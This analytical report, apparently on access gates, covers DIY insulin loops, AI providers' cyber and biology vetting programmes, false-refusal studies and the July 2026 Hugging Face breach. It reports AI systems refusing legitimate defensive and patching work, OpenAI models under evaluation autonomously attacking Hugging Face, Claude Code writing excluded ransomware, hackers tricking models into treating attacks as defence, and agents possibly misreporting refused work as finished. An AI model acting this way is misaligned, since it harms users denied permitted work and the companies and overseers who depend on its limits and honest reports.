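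The system had at least two unauthorised parts. One used its own algorithm to convert an authorised sensor's signal into a glucose value, as Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) explains. The other used glucose values to set the insulin dose. If the converted values were too high, the dosing software could have given far too much insulin while working as its developers intended. The FDA said it was unclear how the malfunction happened, according to the health-care publication AJMC, so this case doesn't show whether the dosing software was at fault.

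Much of the warning concerned companies that were illegally selling unauthorised sensors and components. The FDA advised patients to use only devices it had reviewed, but did not forbid them to use others. It acknowledged that some people chose other systems because of preference or cost, and suggested that they talk to their doctor and insurer.

There is little sign that the warning brought many users back to approved systems. The Looped group on Facebook more than tripled in size between late 2018 and May 2021. The warning also did little to make DIY use safer for those who continued, since its main advice was to stop.

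The regulator is also less likely to hear about harm from a home-built system. US rules require the manufacturer of an approved device to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, but a home-built loop has no manufacturer. The pump and sensor makers have reporting duties for their own products. For faults in the software that connects them, the FDA relies largely on voluntary reports from patients and clinicians to MedWatch, its adverse-event programme. JDRF, a large American type 1 diabetes charity now called Breakthrough T1D, responded to the warning by encouraging people to report.

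Some users may not report problems because they expect a lecture from their doctor, and others may fear that a report will lead to a crackdown. Many take problems to the online community, where the volunteers who write the code can fix them. This provides some monitoring, but the volunteers learn only about the problems users decide to post.

A rough calculation suggests that the FDA might miss many cases of severe low blood sugar caused by home-built systems. Lum's participants used Loop for about 270 person-years and had one severe low attributed to it. At that rate, 9,000 people (the upper estimate of Loop's users in early 2020) would have about 33 such events a year, whereas the FDA's warning described one overdose. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single event, and many of these lows wouldn't need medical treatment. Voluntary reports can't be used to calculate a rate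 of harm, because nobody knows how many people use the systems or what fraction of problems they report.

### Separate approval for pumps, sensors and software

The FDA was meanwhile making it easier for companies to sell the parts of a loop separately. Developing a sensor, a pump and an algorithm as one product is difficult and expensive for a single company, so the agency created a category for each:

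- an integrated continuous glucose monitor, accurate enough for software to dose insulin from its readings
- an alternate controller enabled pump, which can safely take commands from more than one kind of dosing software
- an interoperable automated glycemic controller, the software that calculates the dose and instructs the pump

A company that makes only software can seek clearance for a controller and then pair it with other companies' pumps and sensors. But no authority can force manufacturers to cooperate, as Braune, Lal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Open-source automated insulin delivery*. In early 2023, the interoperable pumps on the US market still worked only with controllers from the same manufacturer, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

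In 2017 JDRF launched an open-protocol initiative to persuade manufacturers to let their devices communicate with other companies' software. JDRF could offer money and publicity, but it had no more power than the FDA to make a company open its pump.

At first, neither effort brought DIY users back into monitored care or made their systems safer. Someone who connected an authorised pump to an authorised sensor with Loop still had an unauthorised system. But the categories gave Loop's developers a type of authorisation to apply for, which mattered later.

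### What professional bodies told doctors

Doctors had to decide what to do about patients who already used these systems. *Open source automated insulin delivery* (Oliver, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) described the legal, governance and risk frameworks as undefined. In a June 2021 survey of 204 Canadian health professionals (Halperin and colleagues), 73% were comfortable supporting commercial systems, but only 22% were comfortable supporting DIY ones.

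The international consensus statement by Braune, Lal and colleagues appeared online in November 2021 and in print in January 2022. Its contributors included 44 health professionals and four legal experts from more than 20 countries. They supported the use of open-source systems in clinical care but declined to recommend them universally over commercial ones. They also asked clinicians to document their decisions and disclaimers and to report adverse events promptly, according to AJMC's *New guidelines offer advice for clinicians*. Nine professional organisations endorsed the statement, but the main Australian ones did not, according to AusDoc's *International panel offers consensus guidance for loopers*.

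This was closer to tolerance than endorsement. A doctor can help someone use a loop more safely without calling it the best choice. The Austrian Diabetes Association's 2024 *Position paper* makes the same distinction. It says that patients install the software themselves and are responsible for using it. Doctors should explain that the software mostly lacks approval and should keep treating the patient, and they may prescribe the approved components. But they shouldn't recommend an open-source system over an approved one.

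Diabetes Canada went further. Halperin and colleagues argue that clinicians should discuss DIY systems alongside commercial ones, and that refusing to support or refer a DIY user may carry more legal risk than helping. They also suggest that clinics could provide space for "build parties", where experienced users help newcomers. Three of the eight members of the working group had used DIY systems, which may help explain its enthusiasm. The group also argues that people may stop coming to appointments if their doctors won't discuss DIY systems, which would leave them with less oversight than before. This is plausible, but it rests on a workshop's conclusions rather than a count of patients who left.

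Of the responses up to this point, professional guidance did the most to bring users into monitored care. A clinician who reviews the glucose and insulin data can correct a dangerous setting, and the patient doesn't have to hide anything. The guidance probably also made unapproved use safer, although nobody has run a trial comparing DIY systems with and without a supportive doctor.

Clinical support can also increase unapproved use. BC Diabetes started patients on open-source systems, so not all of them had begun alone and later returned to care. The clinic also built the systems studied in its young patients. Halperin and colleagues advise against this because people who haven't built their own system may not know how to fix it, and there is no helpline. In China, none of the main commercial systems was on sale when *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic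 Control* described a patient who used AndroidAPS, an unapproved system, in hospital under close medical supervision.

### Tidepool Loop's route to market

Loop eventually became an approved product through Tidepool, an American nonprofit founded by Howard Look, whose daughter used the DIY version. In 2018 Tidepool hired some of Loop's developers to prepare a version for FDA review. JDRF and the Helmsley Charitable Trust together contributed $6 million, MedTech Dive reports.

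Tidepool needed evidence that people could use Loop safely, and thousands were already using it. Lum's study supplied the data. Tidepool employees co-wrote it, and the organisation worked with the DIY community to recruit participants. The FDA thus accepted evidence from people using the kind of unauthorised system it had warned against. That evidence would have been much harder to collect if the agency had tried to eliminate DIY use.

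The FDA received the application for Tidepool Loop on 17 December 2020 and cleared it on 23 January 2023, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K203689*. The review took 767 days, more than seven times as long as the 670G's, though Tidepool may have spent some of that time answering the agency's questions.

FDA clearance didn't get Tidepool's app to patients, because no pump could legally work with it. Tidepool still depended on companies with competing products. Medtronic and Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, had both been development partners, but Medtronic stopped work on a compatible pump and Insulet concentrated on its own automated system.

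A newer company, Sequel Med Tech, brought an algorithm based on Tidepool Loop to market by combining it with a new pump in its twiist system. The FDA cleared the system on 18 March 2024, according to epocrates' *Sequel Med Tech's twiist offers novel insulin management* (2024), and US sales began on 7 July 2025, according to diaTribe's *twiist*. Sales began almost two and a half years after the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, which was longer than the FDA had spent reviewing it.

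The product is less open than Tidepool planned. In 2023 Tidepool planned an app that patients with a prescription could download and pair with various pumps, but by 2026 it offered its algorithm only through other companies' products. The choice of parts is growing slowly, however. Sequel has added a second sensor, and the French company Diabeloop expects its own FDA-cleared algorithm to reach the twiist pump in 2027 (Diabeloop, 2026).

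The FDA's clearance covered Tidepool Loop, which had the testing and controls expected of a manufacturer, but not the free Loop code that people install themselves. A DIY user who moves to twiist gets a closely related algorithm from a company that has to report serious injuries, so the switch replaces unapproved use with monitored use. The system also has some of the features that drew people to DIY, such as control from an Apple Watch and a glucose target as low as 87 mg/dL. It is unclear how many people have switched, and Look said in 2023 that he expected a thriving DIY community to continue.

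Twiist offers little to people outside the United States or to those who want to keep their existing pump. It also works best when users enter their meals, which some DIY users no longer do. Commercial developers are also trying to eliminate this step. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reviewed early results from 24 adults who tested MiniMed's Vivera algorithm, which may be able to keep glucose on target without meal entries.

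## Vetting programmes for cybersecurity and biology use of AI

Unlike patients waiting for an approved insulin system, security professionals and biologists can apply for wider access themselves. Anyone can pay for an OpenAI or Anthropic account, but people whose work keeps triggering the filters need the company's approval to have them relaxed.

Companies vet users because they often can't tell from a request whether the person means harm. A request to find vulnerabilities in some code might come from a programmer who wants to fix them or a criminal who wants to exploit them. OpenAI gave this example in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), where it conceded that earlier restrictions had "created friction for good-faith work". It also expected open-weight models with strong hacking skills to be widely available soon, so it knew that frustrated defenders would have alternatives.

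### How OpenAI's programme grew

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for whole teams, and researchers who wanted more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only level. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for developers, states that the goal is for "very few users" to need the programme.

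By April, some of OpenAI's security partners were complaining that its models refused requests that could serve either attack or defence, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI responded with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) reported that the company also planned to expand the programme to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams. Two days later, OpenAI named 17 participating firms in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Eight were banks or asset managers, and most of the rest were large technology and security companies. Smaller security firms such as Trail of Bits and Semgrep appeared on a separate list of grant recipients.

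In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, its wider cybersecurity programme, and in August it added two access tiers, Blue and Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Trusted Access is now the part of Daybreak that users apply to. The table shows how OpenAI applied the tiers to its models in late November 2026. Sol, Luna, Terra and Astra are versions of its general-purpose models.

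| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
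| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Only organisations can apply for Red, so an independent researcher who passes every check gets fewer refusals on older models but still faces the same safeguards as everyone else on the newest ones.

Even on the older models, Blue does little for the most sensitive work. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on requests for advanced security work, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login. The model responded to 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model is also trained to refuse some requests itself, which probably explains the small difference. OpenAI intends Blue for more routine tasks, such as analysing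 malware and checking patches, and these figures don't show how much it helps with those.

### One applicant's path through Daybreak

Suppose an independent researcher applies for Blue in November 2026. Before the identity check can begin, the researcher needs an eligible paid plan and an account with Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI also rejects anyone under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

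After the identity check, OpenAI considers what the applicant wants to do, how risky it is and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It sets no deadline for a decision, saying only that the identity check may be quick and that the rest depends on its review. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post from the technology vendor WWT, mentions applicants to OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes who reported approval within a business day. These second-hand reports suggest the wait is short for at least some people.

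Organisations apply through a different process. An administrator submits a form, and Persona, an identity-verification company, may check that the business is real. OpenAI then decides which tier the organisation qualifies for, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

Approval takes effect only when the researcher switches Daybreak on. The researcher may then use it only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass the access on to customers. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for security companies that want to use its models to protect their clients. The model will still refuse some requests from Blue users, particularly those that look offensive or ambiguous.

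Access is also easy to lose. OpenAI can withdraw it if the researcher turns off the account-security settings or no longer has a qualifying key. Even after fixing the problem, the researcher has to repeat the identity check and apply again. OpenAI may also temporarily revoke access for customers who connect their own software to its models when it detects enough suspicious activity. Support staff can't overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

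In August 2026 some approved users lost access without having done anything wrong, as far as they could tell. In the OpenAI forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reported that their access disappeared without warning after more than a month of use. Support blamed a technical fault and told them to reapply, but the new check found them ineligible, and Support said it could not restore the old result or change the new one. Others in the thread reported the same problem. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user reported losing access one day after approval.

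OpenAI has since apologised. It says it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Blue accounts, so some of the people who lost access may have been approved by mistake. But users still lost a tool they relied on and nobody would tell them why, which is a good reason to keep another one ready.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a small group of selected organisations, which could use it through Project Glasswing. Other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first had one level and covered Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. In October the company expanded the programme to three tiers (Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access) and began moving Glasswing's members into Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the new arrangement.

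All three tiers include Mythos 5.1, with fewer filters than ordinary users face. Individuals can get only Defense Access, and they need a paid plan. Anthropic works with the US government to review every new applicant for Specialized Access, the top tier, so the company's vetting at that level is partly a government gate.

Applicants must prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have the required security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days with a decision or a request for more information. Customers who use its models through an outside cloud provider wait about five more business days for Mythos, so even a straightforward application could take them more than two weeks. That is fine for planned work but too slow for someone dealing with a break-in.

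Anthropic may turn down organisations that don't mainly do defensive work or whose identity it can't confirm. It also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. An honest security team can therefore be rejected because of its location or customers.

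The approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems. This excludes a good deal of ordinary security work, since much of the industry is paid to work on other people's systems. A consultancy that wants to check its clients' code needs a second approval, and its clients may receive only finished work, such as a report or a patch. Companies that want to build Anthropic's models into a security product can register their interest but can't yet apply.

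Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data to look for misuse, and by default its staff can review activity its automatic systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep it for now. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the records in cloud systems they control. At OpenAI, Daybreak approval doesn't affect a customer's data-retention settings.

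Data retention helps Anthropic catch a vetted user who turns out to be an attacker. But it could also put off companies with confidential code, which have an obvious reason to run an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a November blog post, shows how an application process looks to someone who didn't expect to need one. The blogger, a product engineer, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for easy security improvements in their own product. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The blogger objected to waiting several days, giving up any exemption from data retention and handing over an identity document, all with no guarantee of approval. They added that criminals don't need anyone's approval, because they can use open-weight models with the refusals removed.

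Anthropic says anyone may use its general models to find vulnerabilities in their own code and patch known issues. If the blogger's account is right, the filter blocked work that shouldn't have required vetting, and a faster application process would not have corrected that error. People who are wrongly refused during routine maintenance are also unlikely to think of themselves as security researchers, so many may never apply.

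Vetting could soon matter more. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The Cyber Verification Program is meant to cover new models as they arrive, so approved members may be able to use models that nobody else can buy. If so, unvetted users would keep the models they have but fall further behind vetted users with each new model.

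### How often models refuse defenders

The most detailed study of false refusals in cybersecurity is *Defensive Refusal Bias*, by Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI (2026). They collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They treated every prompt as legitimate because the competition was authorised, and counted how often three models refused.

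Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, refused 6.6%. Refusals were most common for system hardening (43.8%), which means configuring a system to resist attack, and for malware analysis (34.3%). The models refused no requests for help with log analysis.

The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused more often when students stated a legitimate purpose. The refusal rate was 21.8% when students mentioned that they were defenders or were taking part in a competition, and 11.6% when they didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate such statements with attackers, who make them too.

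The researchers tried to test this by rewriting refused prompts to remove the mention of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some of the refused prompts would probably have succeeded if the researchers had sent them again unchanged. The study reports no comparison with unchanged prompts that were sent again.

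Its most dramatic figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts that contained both an attack term and a claim of authorisation, is also its least reliable. The published rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained an attack term, and that only about ten of those also mentioned authorisation, so the figure represents roughly five refusals.

The overall refusal rate of 12.2% is probably too high as well. The researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help", which overcounts them. This method flagged 50% of a sample of 200 responses, but the researchers judged only 35% to be refusals when they checked by hand. The sample must have contained far more refusals than the full set, so these figures can't be used to correct the overall rate.

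Some refusals were not clearly mistakes. One student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The competition allowed this, but some caution is reasonable when a model can't verify the setting.

All three models date from 2024, before either company's vetting programme began. The filters of 2026 work differently. Many are separate systems that monitor a model's input and output and can pass a request to an older model. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol declined 98.5% of requests for advanced security work. This is about eight times the refusal rate in the study, but the two rates aren't comparable because OpenAI tested only the most sensitive kind of request, while the students asked for many kinds of help. The study is more useful for explaining why companies now verify accounts. A model can't confirm a claim of authorisation in a prompt, but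 a company can check it once and apply the result to the whole account.

### Biology

Anthropic's biology filters were much broader when it launched Fable 5. They blocked almost all biology queries, including many that the company knew would be harmless. A classifier, a smaller AI system that examines requests and answers, detected biology and passed the request to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic argues in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

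In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology requests fell back to Opus 5 about 85% less often. The change mostly helped students, health-care professionals and people who wanted to understand their symptoms or lab results. Requests that involve virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to Opus 5, so a working virologist may see very little change. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

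Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives these professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Applicants for the company's *Rare disease research grants* could also be eligible for exemptions if their projects were likely to trigger the biology filters.

None of this shows what biologists do when a filter stops them. The 85% figure counts requests, and a biologist who gave up after the first week would no longer make any. The fallback also makes it easy to stay, since the user automatically gets an answer from Opus 5. The user has then switched models, but to a hosted one that Anthropic can still monitor. Whether biologists stay depends on how much worse that answer is than what they could get from another company or an open-weight model, and that gap may be quite different for a drug designer and a physiology student.

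### How many refused users leave?

At least one defender, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, turned to an open-weight model in July 2026 after closed models' guardrails hampered its response to an attack. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* discusses the incident. The complaints about false refusals and lost accounts show that other people had a motive to switch, but evidence that they did is much harder to find.

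*The safety penalty*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, gives reason to expect that fewer users will switch tools than complain about refusals. It warns that defenders can't have safeguards blocking their work, and advises organisations to track how often their models refuse. But it also says that most security teams can't realistically run frontier-class models in-house, because they lack the computing power, staff and research budget. Cisco was one of the 17 firms that OpenAI named as participants in April, so joining a vetting programme doesn't necessarily end a company's concerns about refusals.

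A team in that position might run a smaller open-weight model only for the tasks its hosted model refuses. The provider would then no longer see the work it considers most sensitive, though its number of active customers would stay the same.

Some refused users will go to another monitored provider instead. WWT advises companies to apply to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes before an emergency. By May, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, and a source told Axios, in *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), that it was roughly on par with Mythos. A power company that Anthropic turned down could therefore have found a comparable monitored model. An independent researcher had no such option, because both companies reserve their higher tiers for organisations.

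The quick approvals and the size of the programmes are evidence against mass diversion, but not strong evidence. OpenAI's "thousands" of individuals referred to a planned expansion, and neither company's account of its programme gives the number of people who applied or failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that filters hinder 10,000 security workers. If 4,000 of them apply and 3,500 pass, the company can truthfully report an approval rate of nearly 90%, yet 65% of those workers are no better off. Some of the 3,500 may still be hindered too, if they needed Red but got Blue.

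OpenAI and Anthropic could produce a much better estimate than anyone outside the companies. They know which accounts triggered a filter, which of those users applied, and which used the service less afterwards. They could compare applicants who narrowly passed with those who narrowly failed, since the two groups should be similar in most other ways. Their records wouldn't show where users took their work instead, so they would also have to ask users, including those who never applied.

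## Hugging Face, July 2026: a defender refused by commercial models

Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, is the best-documented case of a defender who left hosted models after a refusal. An autonomous AI agent attacked its systems from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The intruder later turned out to be a group of OpenAI models under evaluation.

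According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the first warning came from software that uses language models to sort through security alerts. The company removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing passwords and other credentials. To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read the attack's entire log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

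Hugging Face first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but their filters blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would usually have expected, presumably for manual work. Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost to the refusals.

The disclosure did not name the models that refused. A fuller report on 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Forlini quotes the report's statement that they "refused a large part of that work", so the models did some of what Hugging Face asked, though it is unclear how much.

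Some press coverage exaggerated what GLM-5.2 did. Soni and Singh wrote that Hugging Face used it "to rein in a rogue agent", and Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that the company used it to detect the attack. Hugging Face credits it only with the forensic analysis. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) places that analysis after the security team had contained the intrusion. According to OpenAI (2026), containment and analysis were both under way when its staff got in touch. There is no sign that the refusals prolonged the attack. They could still have done harm, because a company that doesn't know which credentials an intruder took can't be sure it has locked the intruder out.

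### Why the filters blocked an investigator

An investigator who wants a model's help with an attack log has to show it the attack. Hugging Face's requests contained real attack commands, code written to exploit flaws and traces of how the intruder controlled the machines it had taken over. This text is the same whether an investigator or an intruder sends it. Both may also ask the same question, such as which stolen credentials worked, though the investigator wants to cancel them and the intruder wants to use them.

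The competition study by Campbell and colleagues seems to conflict with Hugging Face's experience, because none of the three models refused to help with log analysis. The researchers attributed this to the wording of those requests, which had little in common with attacks. Hugging Face's requests closely resembled attacks because they included the attacker's own commands. The company was also using 2026 models with newer filters.

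Another part of the study helps explain why careful wording might not have worked. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.827, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used only attack terms and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, though few prompts contained either, so it had little information to use. The first result suggests that refusals depended on a prompt's general resemblance to harmful requests, which is hard to remove by changing a few words, and an investigator can't reword the evidence.

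Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent that is refused might fail silently and report that it has finished, whereas a person can rephrase the question or do the work by hand. They did not test agents. Hugging Face noticed that its requests were failing, but a smaller team that left an agent to work through a log overnight might not notice.

A provider also cannot believe everyone who claims to be investigating a break-in. Soni and Singh report that hackers in recent attacks tricked models into treating their work as legitimate defence.

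### Refusals and confidential data

Hugging Face said it preferred a model on its own servers because of the refusals and because no attacker data or credentials from the log left the company. The second reason would favour self-hosting even if no provider refused anything.

In July the refusals seem to have mattered more than confidentiality. Hugging Face tried hosted models first, so it was willing to send at least some of the log to another company. If those models had answered, it would probably have finished the job with them. Hugging Face also called confidentiality a "second benefit" in its disclosure, which suggests that it wasn't the original motive.

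Confidentiality may better explain why Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It could have sent the log to a hosting company that offered the model, and that company could have monitored the work. Using its own servers kept the credentials private, but it also meant that no AI provider could monitor the work.

Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack, both to avoid refusals and to protect their data. In the next incident, a company that follows this advice may never try a hosted model, even if filters improve. It would be wrong to attribute all such self-hosting to access gates.

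Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was giving feedback to the providers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further. He posted on X that all defenders needed more powerful models "without restrictions", and told Forlini that open models let the company work "without asking anyone's permission". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it gains if other companies draw the same conclusion.

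### Calls to change the filters

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. This goes too far, because a filter on a hosted model can still stop a careless or unskilled attacker who couldn't run a large open-weight model. The Hugging Face case shows that the filter also blocks legitimate users, but it doesn't show that the filter is useless against attackers.

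The analysts Soni and Singh interviewed were more careful. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, said that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari of the investment bank Baird agreed that the restrictions were creating an opening for competitors, but said the answer was "not simply to remove them". Kothari wanted providers to replace uniform refusals with different levels of access for different users.

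OpenAI was already doing this through Trusted Access for Cyber, and it responded to Hugging Face's complaint by admitting the company to the program. When Reuters asked whether safeguards were hindering security work, OpenAI pointed to its statement announcing that decision. Anthropic, whose models had refused, did not immediately comment. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* listed incident response among the tasks that the new Blue tier would make easier.

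The case also complicates proposals to ban Chinese models in the United States. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a ban would have removed the model Hugging Face fell back on. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors, but warns that the harm from losing them may become clear only during an attack. The argument is good, but Sherman overstates it by suggesting that a ban would have left Hugging Face unable to defend itself. The company could still have analysed the log more slowly by hand, or looked for a model from another American provider.

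### Andrew Ng's code review

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online-course company Coursera, soon reported a similar experience. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent that Ng's team had released the week before. The team wanted to find flaws in its code before an attacker did.

The team tried Anthropic's Claude Code, running Fable 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex mapped out ways an attacker might get in and then refused to go further. Claude Code apparently tried to continue with a less capable model. The team then switched to two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which it ran in OpenWorker itself. Ng writes that this let the team complete the review and gain confidence in the system's security, but he doesn't report what the models found.

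This is in one respect stronger evidence of substitution than the Hugging Face case. Nobody was attacking OpenWorker and the code was already public, so neither an emergency nor confidentiality can explain the switch. The team also could have used a weaker hosted model but didn't.

The evidence that Ng's team moved to unmonitored use is weaker. Ng doesn't say where the two models ran, and a hosting company may have been able to see the requests. Ng also doesn't mention applying to either vetting programme. Ng was promoting OpenWorker and campaigning for open-weight models, although an earlier letter, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, accepted that models should refuse some requests, such as for help with clearly criminal acts. Ng adds that "a number of security officers" had complained about refusals, but doesn't say how many complained or how many of them switched.

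### Would earlier enrolment have prevented the switch?

By July, OpenAI had been accepting applications for five months. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026), approved users met fewer refusals when they analysed malware, worked out what a compiled program did or wrote rules for detecting attacks. These tasks make up much of an incident responder's work. The filters still blocked credential theft and techniques for hiding or staying in a system. Attack logs can be full of both, so approval might not have unblocked every request.

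The models known to have refused were Anthropic's, however, so membership of OpenAI's programme would not have changed their responses. Anthropic's own Cyber Verification Program seems to have covered Opus but not Fable at that time. If Hugging Face had belonged to both programmes, it would probably have met fewer refusals from Opus and could have tried an OpenAI model next.

Earlier enrolment would therefore probably have kept at least some of the work on hosted models, since Hugging Face wanted to use them. But this is a guess about how the filters would have treated one unusual log. OpenAI and Anthropic could test this by running the log, with Hugging Face's permission and the credentials removed, through the versions that approved users had in July.

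Applying after the first refusal would almost certainly have been too slow. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes Claude Code refusing in April to answer a question about the settings of a common programming tool. Anthropic approved Helton's application "a few days" later. The whole attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days, and the company needed its analysis within hours.

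This is the emergency-access problem. Vetting works for people who know in advance that they will need access, but a company may not discover the filters until it is under attack. Even Hugging Face, which knows far more about AI models than most companies, wrote that it had not anticipated the restriction.

A provider can grant access faster when it chooses to. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered that its own models were behind the breach on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials. By the next day, OpenAI had given Hugging Face access to its programme. But OpenAI knew who Hugging Face was, had evidence of the attack in its own systems and had caused the emergency, none of which would be true for a regional hospital that called on a Saturday night.

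Fast approval is risky because an emergency is easy to invent, and claimed urgency pressures the reviewer to skip checks. Approving a genuine victim is also risky, because an intruder who already controls the victim's email or staff accounts might be able to use the newly approved account too. Ordinary checks may not be very strong either. After Anthropic approved Helton for security work, Claude Code wrote ransomware on request, although the approval had specifically excluded ransomware.

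In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter about the growing threat of AI-enabled attacks. It proposed, among other things, that frontier AI companies give defenders their most capable response models during major incidents. The signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The proposal would also do little for a small company if nobody else considered its break-in a major incident.

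### How far one case can be generalised

Hugging Face's switch is clearer evidence of substitution than any of the usage figures for open-weight models. The company tried the gated models, was refused, and moved the same task to another model within days, so a general trend towards cheaper open-weight models can't explain the change. A skilled, legitimate user under time pressure moved to a tool that no AI provider could monitor. Most of the details come from Hugging Face, but OpenAI confirms that the company was already using open models for its investigation when the two teams made contact.

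We can learn almost nothing about the diversion share from this case. Hugging Face had the hardware and staff and knew open-weight models unusually well, so it was among the companies most likely to switch. One reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a small model would be enough for people who couldn't afford such powerful servers. A company that met the same refusals and went back to reading logs by hand would have had much less reason to publish an account.

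The case is also a poor example of a gate increasing harm through diversion. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a crime against itself, so switching to an unmonitored tool created little obvious danger. The gate delayed the company when it had little time to spare. In the break-even rule, that delay counts under *b*, the benefit that users forgo, while *u*, the harm done with the unmonitored tool, was close to zero.

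The diversion was partial and may not be permanent. By 21 July OpenAI was helping Hugging Face use OpenAI's models to improve its defences, which brought some of its security work back under a provider's monitoring. But Hugging Face's own advice suggests that it will keep a self-hosted model ready.

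## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month before the attack on Hugging Face, a US government order cut off every user of Anthropic's newest models at once. This cutoff should be a better test of how ordinary users respond to a gate, because Hugging Face was a single company with an urgent job.

### Three days on sale

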